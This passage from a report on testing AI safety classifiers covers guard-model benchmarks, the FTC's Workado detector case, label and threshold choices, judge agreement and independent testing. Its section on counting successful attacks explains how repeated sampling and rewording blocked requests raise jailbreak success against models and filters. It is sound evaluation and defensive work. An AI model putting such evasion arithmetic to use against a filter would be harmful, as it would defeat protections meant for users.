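| New items from the same source, collected after training | Can show up | Hidden | Hidden |
| Items from a source absent from the training data | Can show up | Can show up | Shows up only if the new source resembles the traffic |
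| Random sample of the service's own traffic | Can show up | Can show up | Can show up |

Harmful requests are so rare that a random sample of traffic must be much larger to measure recall than to measure the false positive rate. A reasonable compromise is to measure the false positive rate on real traffic and recall on harmful items from several sources that the developer didn't use.

### The Workado detector

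Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold an AI-text detector by advertising an accuracy score measured on the wrong population of texts. The US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought a case over that score. The detector labelled writing as human or AI-generated, so it was not a safety classifier, but it was a text classifier with two possible answers and a single advertised accuracy figure.

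According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised that the detector could tell human from AI-generated text with 98% accuracy, or 98.3% in some advertisements. It also claimed that the detector could recognise text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The FTC alleges that Workado had neither built nor trained the underlying model and had not tested the detector on the marketing copy and other plain text that its customers typically submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it for free. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

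The students' documentation supports the account of the training data. Sivesind and Winje report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that they trained their academic detectors on 20,000 items from a collection of research abstracts. The model that Workado allegedly used reached 98.2% accuracy on abstracts, with 99.7% recall and 96.8% precision. The advertised figure was therefore about right for research abstracts written by people or ChatGPT, and repeating the test on a new batch of them would probably have confirmed it.

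According to the complaint, the students' best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-generated items. If half of the test items were AI-generated and both figures came from the same test, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written texts, compared with about 3% of the human-written research abstracts. In that case, the decline was almost entirely in recall, which fell from 99.7% to 53.2%, and a customer who tested the detector only on human writing would have seen almost no change.

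When the FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, it said the complaint had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content in "independent testing". In the complaint, 53.2% is the recall for AI-generated text, and the accuracy is 74.5%. An FTC official also compared the product to a coin toss, but a coin would wrongly flag half of all human writing, and on the estimate above the detector flagged about 4%. The comparison is fair only for customers who want to know whether a detector will catch their AI-generated copy, a narrower use that the complaint also describes. The testing was also only partly independent, because the students had no stake in Workado's sales but had built the model they were testing.

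Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the FTC never had to prove them. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, approved by three votes to none and issued on 21 August 2025, makes formal findings only on the company's identity, the FTC's jurisdiction and the public interest in the proceeding. The commissioners had "reason to believe" that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, but this remains an allegation.

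The order prohibits Workado from making any claim about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless the claim is not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for the claim when making it. Workado must keep the data, protocols and statistical analyses behind such claims. The records must include any steps it took to avoid overlap between training and test data, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected use. These two requirements correspond closely to contamination and population mismatch. Workado must also email its subscribers about the settlement and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and annually for three more years. The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the government goes to court over a violation.

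The FTC's order does not require Workado to have anyone else test the detector. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked for independent testing during the public comment period. The FTC declined, saying that the evidence requirement was sufficient and that the evidence could include independent tests.

The public may see less evidence than early descriptions of the settlement implied. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes an additional duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such provision, though one of its definitions still refers to it, and the FTC told commenters that it was issuing the order without modifications. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against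 another company, Rytr, partly on the ground that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency does not appear to have changed the Workado order since August 2025.

### Guard models on public and unseen prompts

The change in the kind of text is enough to explain Workado's drop, but a large drop among guard models in November 2025 is harder to explain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Accuracy was lower on the new prompts for all nine models for which Young tabulates both figures. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

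Sampling error can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop from 91% on the public prompts. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, which gives a Wilson interval from 26.6% to 41.8%. The interval would be wider if some prompts resembled one another, but it would hardly reach 91%. Granite Guardian classified 72 correctly, which gives an interval from 41.6% to 57.7%. Its score on the public prompts lies inside that range, so its apparent decline could be due to chance.

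The two sets also have different proportions of harmful prompts, which complicates comparing accuracy. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones (135 of 145). A model that handles harmless prompts better than harmful ones will be less accurate on the new set even if both of its error rates stay the same. Young reports accuracy separately for harmful and harmless prompts only on the full test, but those figures put limits on recall in each part. Qwen3Guard caught 767 of the 935 harmful prompts overall. It classified 49 new prompts correctly, and at most ten of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the new harmful prompts.

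| Guard model | Recall on public harmful prompts | Recall on new harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49% to 51% | 46% to 53% |

These ranges account for the missing breakdown but not for sampling error. The change in proportions explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's drop but may explain all of Granite Guardian's.

Granite Guardian's score was stable, but too low to justify deploying it. It correctly classified only half of the harmful prompts and 66% of the harmless ones. Young reports that it let 12.5% of the harmful prompts through, so more than a third were neither correctly flagged nor passed, presumably because the scoring software could not find a clear verdict in its answers. The new set also contains only ten harmless prompts, too few to show much about false alarms on unfamiliar content.

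Young raises contamination as a possible cause of Qwen3Guard's results, but there are others. The new prompts were written to be difficult, in styles that seemed likely to defeat the guard models, so a model that had never seen any of the public prompts might also have done much worse on the new ones. Qwen3Guard may instead have learned the style of public benchmarks without having trained on the particular items. Young acknowledges that the results cannot separate these explanations.

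Separating these explanations would take a different experiment. Researchers could search the model's training data for the public prompts and close variants, or write new prompts that match the public ones in subject, style and difficulty, so that novelty is the only important difference. If Qwen3Guard's score still fell sharply on the matched prompts, memorised test items would be a much more likely explanation. For now, a buyer can conclude that the model's public score did not carry over to these 145 prompts, which is a good reason to test it on prompts from the buyer's own service.

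### When scores fall but the ranking holds

By 2019, image recognition developers had spent almost ten years competing on the same test images in two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and many people suspected that the models had become too closely adapted to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new, matched test set for each dataset by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

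For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues used only photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in a similar period. At least ten crowd workers looked at each photograph, following instructions based on the original ones. The share of workers who said the photograph showed a given object was its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the object. The researchers then drew 10,000 photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection behind that dataset, and two of the researchers took the role of the original student labellers.

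Accuracy fell for every model, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error on 10,000 images is only about one point either way, so bad luck was not the reason. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. The original ImageNet leader came third on the new images and the original number four came first, with a difference between them too small to measure. Across all the ImageNet models, a straight line described the relation well:

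new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

Two models with original scores of 70% and 80% would therefore score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new images. Both would lose more than 11 points, but the gap between them would grow from 10 points to about 11.

The slope of 1.11 is evidence about why scores fell on the new images. If developers had raised their scores by adapting models to the old test images, the later, higher-scoring models should have gained less on new images than on old ones, and the slope would be below 1. Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1 on both datasets (the slope for CIFAR-10 was 1.69). They concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, but they couldn't exclude a form of over-adaptation that lowers every model's score by about the same number of points.

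To see how much the choice of images mattered, Recht and colleagues assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, using photographs that more of the workers had recognised. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the matched set, 3.2 points below on the first new set, and 2.1 points above on the second, which used the most easily recognised photographs. They had checked all three sets for wrong labels, and changing only the rule for choosing among correctly labelled images moved the average by about 14 points.

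Some of the drop on the matched set came from the matching itself. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that votes from about ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a photograph is. The new Flickr pool probably contained more unclear photographs than the original dataset, whose creators had already removed many such images. A high vote for a new photograph was therefore more likely to be luck, and the matched set ended up with images that were harder to recognise than their votes indicated. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

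People who replicate filter tests can easily make the same mistake. Suppose two teams each keep only prompts that all three of their annotators call harmful. If each annotator calls a clear case harmful 95% of the time and a borderline one 60% of the time, 86% of clear prompts and 22% of borderline ones will get a unanimous vote. If borderline prompts make up 10% of the first team's candidates and 50% of the second team's, they will make up about 3% of the first test set and 20% of the second. A filter that catches 97% of clear prompts and 60% of borderline ones will then score 96% in the first test and 90% in the second, even though every prompt in both sets had a unanimous vote. Three new annotators would reveal the difference in the sets, because they would unanimously call about 84% of the first set harmful but only 73% of the second.

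The ImageNet result suggests that the ranking of two filters may hold on new test data even when both scores fall. The ranking is enough for a company choosing between the two, but a company that requires 95% recall before deployment needs the recall score itself to replicate. A vendor's accurate statement that its filter beats the competition on a benchmark is therefore no evidence that the filter meets that requirement.

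A buyer also can't assume that models will rank in the same order on new data. Among the nine guard models in Young's comparison, Qwen3Guard went from first place on the public prompts to fifth on the new ones, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B went from eighth to second. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, is only 0.1. A straight line through the nine pairs of scores has a slope of about 0.15, compared with 1.11 for ImageNet, so an extra point on the public prompts went with almost no extra accuracy on the new ones. By the reasoning of Recht and colleagues, this would suggest that the models had adapted too closely to public benchmarks if the new test set had been built the same way as the old ones, but Young's prompts were deliberately different. Nine models are also too few to estimate a slope very precisely.

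To find out why scores drop on new data, a team should collect two new sets, one built the same way as the original test set and one drawn from the service's own traffic, and run several filters on both. If one filter's score drops far more than the others' on the first set, its developer may have trained or tuned it on the original items. If all the scores drop by a similar amount, the new items are probably harder. If a filter keeps its score on the first set but does badly on the traffic set, the original source did not represent the service well, and the team should use the traffic results to set the threshold and decide whether the filter meets the deployment bar.

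## Repeating the test with different labels, settings and scorers

Two careful teams can test the same guard model on the same prompts and get very different results if they score its verdicts differently. Alibaba's Qwen Guard gives one of three verdicts: safe, unsafe or controversial. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) counted "controversial" as unsafe and found that the model caught 84.0% of disallowed items, the highest recall of the 14 models they tested. They also calculated from the same verdicts that counting "controversial" as safe would lower recall to 46.8% and put the model in tenth place.

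A second team may also change the label policy, the threshold, the software version, the prompt or policy given to the classifier, or the scorer (the person or program that decides whether an output counts as correct). Any of these changes can mean that the team is testing a different claim from the original one.

### Three comparisons of guard models

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench from 40 datasets, five of them new. IBM Research reports in *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that its Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places when the leaderboard opened. Harsh and colleagues at the company Domyn built a second comparison from items in four public datasets. Artificial Analysis produced the third, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, in partnership with NVIDIA, which made several of the models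 tested.

| Test | Data | Main metric | Settings | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | 40 datasets | F1 | Prompts and AI answers, in five languages | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, 86% |
| Harsh and colleagues | 79,331 items from HarmBench, StrongREJECT, RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails | Recall | English prompts only; "controversial" counts as unsafe | Qwen Guard 4B, 84.0% |
| Artificial Analysis | 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest | F1, averaged over the three datasets | Prompts only; each model's documented prompt format, or a policy written by the firm | No overall recommendation; the firm says the choice depends on the use |

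The tests overlap very little. Granite Guardian appears in all three, but the leading version on GuardBench was 3.1, Harsh and colleagues tested 3.3, and Artificial Analysis tested 4.1. The last two groups tested the same versions of four models (WildGuard, Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and one of NVIDIA's Nemotron guards) but had no datasets in common.

### Labels made under different rules

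Guard-model benchmarks often use ad hoc lists of risks, according to *GuardSet-X* (2025), and the same category can have different implications in different fields. The labels can also come from a program built for another purpose. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, 85% of the items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentences published in 2020 with scores from Perspective API. Perspective, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw, scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that other people would probably quit the conversation.

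Harsh and colleagues labelled an item unsafe if the highest of seven Perspective scores, for attributes such as threats and profanity, was above 0.5. For these items, "recall" means the share of Perspective's positives that the guard model also flags, so letting a rude but harmless remark through counts as a miss. All 35,938 allowed items come from the same collection, so the false positive rate also depends on Perspective. Each score averages the prompt's score with that of the sentence's original continuation, although the test covers only prompts, so a mild prompt with a vicious continuation could count as unsafe.

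Harsh and colleagues recalculated the results with other cut-offs for the label, keeping the models' answers as they were.

| Perspective score above which an item is "unsafe" | Unsafe items | Qwen Guard recall | Qwen Guard precision | Qwen Guard F1 (rank) | Granite Guardian F1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71.2% | 96.5% | 81.9% (1st) | 69.2% (6th) |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6% (2nd) | 72.6% (4th) |
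| 0.7 | 24.4% | 92.3% | 33.8% | 49.4% (10th) | 55.3% (1st) |

They describe the ranking as stable, which is true of the top three by recall. But by F1, Qwen Guard falls from first to tenth as the cut-off rises, because it flags many items that the stricter rule counts as allowed. They also justify the 0.5 cut-off by saying that F1 peaks there, but F1 is higher at 0.4 for each of their five leading models.

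Prompts that people wrote to be harmful can have bad labels too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 prompts that another team had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. For the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in seven. The original team had reported success rates above 80% for attacks in this category on two OpenAI models, and Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. If such prompts were used to test a filter, each one that the filter correctly let through would count as a miss.

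### Different thresholds

The cut-off in the table determines which answers are right, while the classifier's own threshold determines what it flags. Qwen Guard's "controversial" verdict works like an adjustable threshold. The published recall and precision imply that the model wrongly flagged about 46% of the allowed items when "controversial" counted as unsafe, and about 7% when it counted as safe. An operator who picked the model for its 84% recall would also have to accept the 46% false-positive rate.

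Matching false positive rates changes the comparison with larger models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had a recall of only 24.9%, and Harsh and colleagues call models like it dangerously conservative. But its recall and precision imply a false positive rate of about 7% (a chart in the same paper implies about 21%). At 7%, Qwen Guard's recall is 46.8%, which is still a large lead, but one of 22 points instead of 59.

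When two teams get different results using different thresholds, either team can check whether the thresholds explain the difference. The team plots the classifier's ROC curve on its own data, then marks the recall and false positive rate that each team published. If both points lie on the curve, within sampling error, the thresholds explain the difference. If one point lies well off the curve, something besides the threshold differs between the tests.

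The rule for combining scores also affects the results. Harsh and colleagues counted an item as flagged by DuoGuard, a small open model, if its score in any of twelve risk categories exceeded 0.5. If each category wrongly flagged 1% of allowed items, independently of the others, the combined false positive rate would be 11.4%.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a mismatch between what the classifier detects and what the labels describe. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

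### Different instructions to the classifier

Because gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the operator supplies, labels made under another policy can mark a correct verdict as wrong.

Suppose annotators mark every rude comment in a set of 1,000 and find 500. An operator's policy forbids only threats and attacks on protected groups, which make up 150 of the rude comments and none of the others. A classifier that applies this policy perfectly flags those 150. Measured against the annotators' labels, it has 100% precision but 30% recall, so it appears to miss most of the harmful content.

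The published results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b show a similar pattern, with 81% precision and 25% recall. Harsh and colleagues gave it policy prompts for their own safety categories, which they based on a NIST risk framework, and scored it against labels from other sources. It caught 81% of the HarmBench items and 83% of the StrongREJECT items, which were all written as harmful requests, but only 20% of the RealToxicityPrompts items. A mismatch between policy and labels is a plausible reason for the gap. However, the model also caught only 36% of the BeaverTails items, which people had labelled. They used yet another set of categories, so it is unclear how many of the misses violated the policy the model was given.

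Even a developer with access to the right policy can have trouble matching it to old labels. When OpenAI tested the model on its 2022 moderation dataset, it had to adapt one of its internal policies because the rules had changed since then. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy, which exempts harmless mentions of sensitive topics, and used it for all three datasets. The firm published the full wording, so a later team can repeat the test exactly or see where the policy differs from a dataset's labels. One of the policy's examples classes a romance scene between consenting adults as safe. If a dataset's annotators had labeled sexual content as disallowed, the model would be marked wrong for following the policy.

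For a fair test, the evaluator labels every item under the exact policy that the classifier receives. The evaluator can then change the policy, relabel the same items and check that the verdicts change where the labels do. OpenAI's internal test comes close to this, but it is severe because it requires the right verdict under every one of several policies. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. If errors under different policies were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so an outsider can't convert the score into an error rate for any one policy.

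Instructions also matter for other guard models. GuardReasoner's developers trained it to reason before giving a verdict, but Harsh and colleagues asked it for a single word. Their result may be a poor guide to how well it does with its usual prompt.

### Different versions

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how much the scores from Perspective, a hosted classifier, had changed since 2020. In February 2023 they used it to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts texts. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 for toxicity had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (They report a 49% drop, but these counts give 46%.) About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The dataset's creators had drawn 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. On the new scores,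 5,228 were left in the top quarter.

The updates also changed which language models looked safest. HELM, a public benchmark run at Stanford, used Perspective to score the text that each model produced, and kept those scores when it added newer models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text for all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM had been active for only about six months. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th to 23rd.

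Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem because authors often copied the scores of older methods from earlier papers. Perspective had started giving the same text lower toxicity scores, so a new method could look better than an old one just because it was scored later. Rescoring the same outputs from a method called UDDIA, only a few months after its paper came out, lowered the average toxicity of the worst output per prompt from 33.2% to 23.6%.

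This history also affects the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, who do not mention rescoring RealToxicityPrompts. They probably used the scores published with it, in which case many of their "unsafe" labels would have changed in the 2023 check. Some of the misses they count against guard models may be sentences that Perspective no longer scores as toxic.

Nobody will be able to repeat that check after Perspective closes. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, point out that it never let researchers stay on one version or see a log of changes. They have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets,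 which researchers can still study after the closure but can't use to score new text.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that authors publish the scored text and the date they scored it. They also advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set, a fixed group of texts to rescore whenever they add a new model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every model. An operator who rents a hosted filter can use a control set the same way before comparing this month's results with last month's.

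Even a filter with downloadable weights needs an exact version name. Harsh and colleagues list the 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard in their main table but the 4-billion version in their appendix. Test sets also have versions. *nemotron content safety*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, gives the metric, threshold and testing software for each score, but lists the dataset revision as "unspecified" for OpenAI's moderation dataset and XSTest.

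### Automated scorers and Cohen's kappa

To test an output filter, a team needs labels showing which answers were harmful. In large tests, a language model called a judge usually assigns these labels. Teams often check a judge by reporting how often it agrees with a second scorer, but the agreement rate can be very misleading when harmful answers are rare.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, describe a platform for attacking AI models and grading their answers. Their judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and they compared it with WildGuard, an open guard model of a different lineage. On 1,175 answers to direct harmful requests, the two agreed 98.3% of the time about whether the answer was harmful, which for the judge meant full compliance with the request. The published figures imply roughly these counts:

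| | WildGuard: harmful | WildGuard: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: full compliance | 19 | 18 |
| Judge: anything less | 2 | 1,136 |

Nearly all of the agreement between the judge and WildGuard is on harmless answers. Of the 37 answers that the judge labelled full compliance, WildGuard marked only about half as harmful.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the chance agreement,

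κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement, pₑ, is how often the scorers would agree if each kept its overall rate of "harmful" verdicts but assigned them at random. The judge's rate is 3.1% and WildGuard's is 1.8%, so they would both say "harmful" 0.06% of the time and both say "harmless" 95.1% of the time, which makes pₑ about 95.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.983 − 0.952) / (1 − 0.952), or 0.65, meaning that the scorers achieved about two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

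WildGuard and the judge agreed on 62.1% of 290 answers from multi-turn attacks, with a kappa of 0.28. WildGuard labeled 59% of the answers harmful, but the judge found full compliance in only 35%. When Wang and colleagues also counted the judge's "partial compliance" verdicts as harmful, agreement rose to 77.9% and kappa to 0.53, though neither scorer's verdicts had changed.

Kappa depends on the mix of outcomes in a sample, and Wang and colleagues chose the 290 answers to include a range of outcomes. The fall from 0.65 to 0.28 therefore doesn't isolate how much harder long conversations are to score. Suppose two scorers each catch 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If 3% of the answers are harmful, the scorers agree 97% of the time and kappa is 0.56. If half are harmful, they agree 83% of the time and kappa is 0.65. Neither the agreement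 rate nor kappa is comparable between samples with different shares of harmful answers, so a team should publish the full table of counts.

Human scorers also disagree about borderline answers. On 50 answers that two people labelled, their kappa for full compliance was 0.56. The judge's kappa with human labels was 0.61 on a larger set of 140, so by this measure it did not do noticeably worse than a second person. It found 94% of the answers that people called full compliance, but people agreed with only 58% of its "full compliance" verdicts. If an evaluator used those verdicts as labels to test an output filter, a filter that agreed perfectly with the human labels would appear to have a recall of 58%.

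Changing the judge can change a result substantially. Of the same 190 answers, GPT-4o labelled 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. In all 14 cases where they differed on full compliance, GPT-4o applied the label and GPT-5.2 did not. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 partly because GPT-4o was also the attacker and one of the models under attack.

Software can also misread a guard model's answers. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did badly on Young's public prompts, although IBM lists it as third on GuardBench. Young's software probably failed to read many of the model's answers, which would explain part of the low score. Rescoring the saved outputs with another program would be an easy way to check.

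### Counting successful attacks

Some evaluators test a filter by trying to get harmful requests past it in a working system. They report an attack success rate, the share of attack goals for which a judge finds that the system produced disallowed content. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two such rates is valid only if both estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are accurate.

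Judge errors can make two equally safe systems look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the judge's true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%. Working backwards, the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system's answers, against 90% and 30% on the second's. An evaluator who knows both rates for a system can recover the true figure as (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), but must estimate them separately for each system. A single accuracy figure for the judge is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another team's observation that judges often mistook one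 of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

Two success rates can also differ because one attacker had more tries. A 2023 paper reported that its method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded for 89% of harmful prompts against one of Meta's Llama 2 models, compared with 31% for a rival method. Generation Exploitation generated 392 answers to each prompt, eight from each of 49 sampling configurations, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The rival method generated only one answer per prompt. If one try succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

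Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent each of 160 plain prompts to another Llama 2 model 50 times, using a setting that makes answers highly random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the most successful of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries. The judges in the two experiments weren't identical, so the five-point gap is only a rough comparison.

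The number of tries also matters for a filter, but an attacker has to reword a blocked request each time, because resending the same text to a classifier with fixed weights gains nothing. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success. A developer could therefore report that a filter blocks 95% of these messages while a tester reports that 64% of attackers get through, and both could be right.

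### What the protocols explain

Different models lead GuardBench and the test by Harsh and colleagues, but that is not strong evidence that the results conflict. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen Guard dates from October 2025, so the model was probably not on the leaderboard when IBM announced its result. The two rankings also use different metrics. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard has the highest F1 and accuracy in the test by Harsh and colleagues, where Granite Guardian is fourth by F1 and second by accuracy.

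The choice of datasets can also change an F1 score greatly. About 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, while 44% of XSTest's are unsafe. A filter with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both would have an F1 of 65% on ToxicChat and 86% on XSTest. Artificial Analysis gives the two datasets equal weight, although ToxicChat has eleven times as many prompts. Equal weighting prevents the largest dataset from dominating the average, but the average still depends on the weights as well as on the models.

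The protocols don't explain every difference in results. Granite Guardian's F1 was 86% on GuardBench and 73% in the test by Harsh and colleagues, but the version, datasets, languages and source of the labels all changed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Unexplained differences also appear within a single test, where the models had the same items and labels. Qwen Guard caught all 103 HarmBench items but only 84 of the 154 StrongREJECT items, while the four models ranked just below it caught all 154. Harsh and colleagues suggest "dataset-specific biases", but that doesn't identify a cause.

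They also leave open why some large models missed so much. They suggest that developers may have tuned larger models to avoid false alarms, and they say that performance falls as size increases. But across their 14 models, the correlation between size and recall is slightly positive, at 0.21, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The low scores of Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard may therefore have nothing to do with size.

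A fairly small experiment would narrow this down. Someone could run the four models that Harsh and colleagues and Artificial Analysis have in common on each collection of data with each team's instructions, and save every answer. If a model's score depended mainly on the collection, the items or labels would explain the difference. If it depended mainly on the instructions, buyers would know to test the exact instructions they plan to use.

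### When a failed replication counts

When so many choices can change a score, a developer can blame any failed replication on a difference in protocol, such as stricter annotators or a badly worded prompt. Sometimes the developer is right. But if every difference is accepted as an excuse, no replication can count against the developer's claim.

The way out is for the developer to list the changes that the claim should survive, as the National Academies advise, and to do so before anyone repeats the test. For a filter that a company will use on one service, the list might look like this:

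| Change in the second test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the same service | Recall and false positive rate stay within the agreed tolerance |
| New annotators, trained on the same label policy | The same |
| Newly written scoring code | The same |
| Another threshold | Both rates move along the filter's ROC curve |
| Another label policy | No prediction; the claim doesn't cover it |
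| A new version of the filter | No prediction; the new version needs its own test |

If recall falls from 95% to 80% after a change in the first three rows, and sampling error can't explain the drop, the claim has failed as written. The developer may suspect that the new annotators caused the drop, which the teams can test by having the original annotators label the same items. If recall stays at 80%, the annotators weren't the cause. If it returns to 95%, the result depends on who applies the policy, and the developer has to withdraw the claim that it doesn't.

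This kind of check needs a saved record of every item, label, output and setting. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published code often omits the calculation of attack success rates. The logged data also lacked the detail they needed for their reanalysis, so they had to run new experiments.

A developer could make a claim harder to refute by listing few changes under which it should hold, but buyers would see how narrow the claim was. A recall figure that holds only with the developer's annotators is of little use to a company whose own staff will decide what counts as a violation.

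## What an independent tester adds

A developer who repeats a test in-house can detect bad luck and many mistakes, but buyers tend to trust a result more when somebody else produces it. How much more they should trust it depends on two kinds of independence that are easy to confuse. The first is the tester's independence, which means they didn't build the classifier and don't gain from a good score. The second is the independence of the test materials, which means the prompts, labels, scoring code and assumptions differ from those in the first test.

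A tester can be independent of the developer without the new test being independent of the old one, and the reverse is also possible. A university researcher with no ties to the developer might run the filter on the developer's own test file. The researcher has no reason to favour the filter, but every wrong label in the file will distort the new result just as it distorted the old one. A second team inside the company might instead draw new prompts from live traffic, have new annotators label them and write its own scoring code. Its test would share far fewer errors with the first, although the team's employer would like the filter to pass.

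Using testers who are neither employed nor funded by the developer mostly guards against self-serving choices, such as leaving out an inconvenient group of prompts or keeping a bad result private. If the testers also use their own test materials, this guards against honest mistakes.

### Five possible testers

| Tester | Interest in the result | Errors it can still share with the first test |
|---|---|---|
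| The same team | Built the filter and wants to release it | All of them, except in the parts it deliberately replaces |
| A second internal team | Has the same employer | The company's label policy, data sources, in-house software and beliefs about its users |
| A paid contractor | Wants the client to hire it again | Errors in anything the client supplies, which may include the policy, the test items and the list of risks to cover |
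| A government institute | Has no sales at stake, but may need the developer's goodwill to get access | Flaws in public benchmarks, shared testing software and settings that the developer supplied |
| An unaffiliated researcher | Has no sales at stake, but may find a striking failure easier to publish | Flaws in public benchmarks and popular automated judges |

Testers lower in the table are more financially independent of the developer, but the errors they share with the first test don't decrease at the same rate. An unaffiliated researcher who uses a well-known benchmark and the same automated judge as the developer may share more of those errors than a careful internal team would. Outsiders can also introduce new errors, for instance by giving a guard model the wrong prompt format.

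The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is an example of the government tester in the table. AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the name change, that outside evaluators owe much of their legitimacy to having no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. A contractor often lacks that freedom. AISI thought at the time that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. It also released its testing software, Inspect, for other evaluators to use. Sharing software saves a lot of work, but if a developer and an institute both score their tests with it, a bug could affect both results and their agreement wouldn't reveal it.

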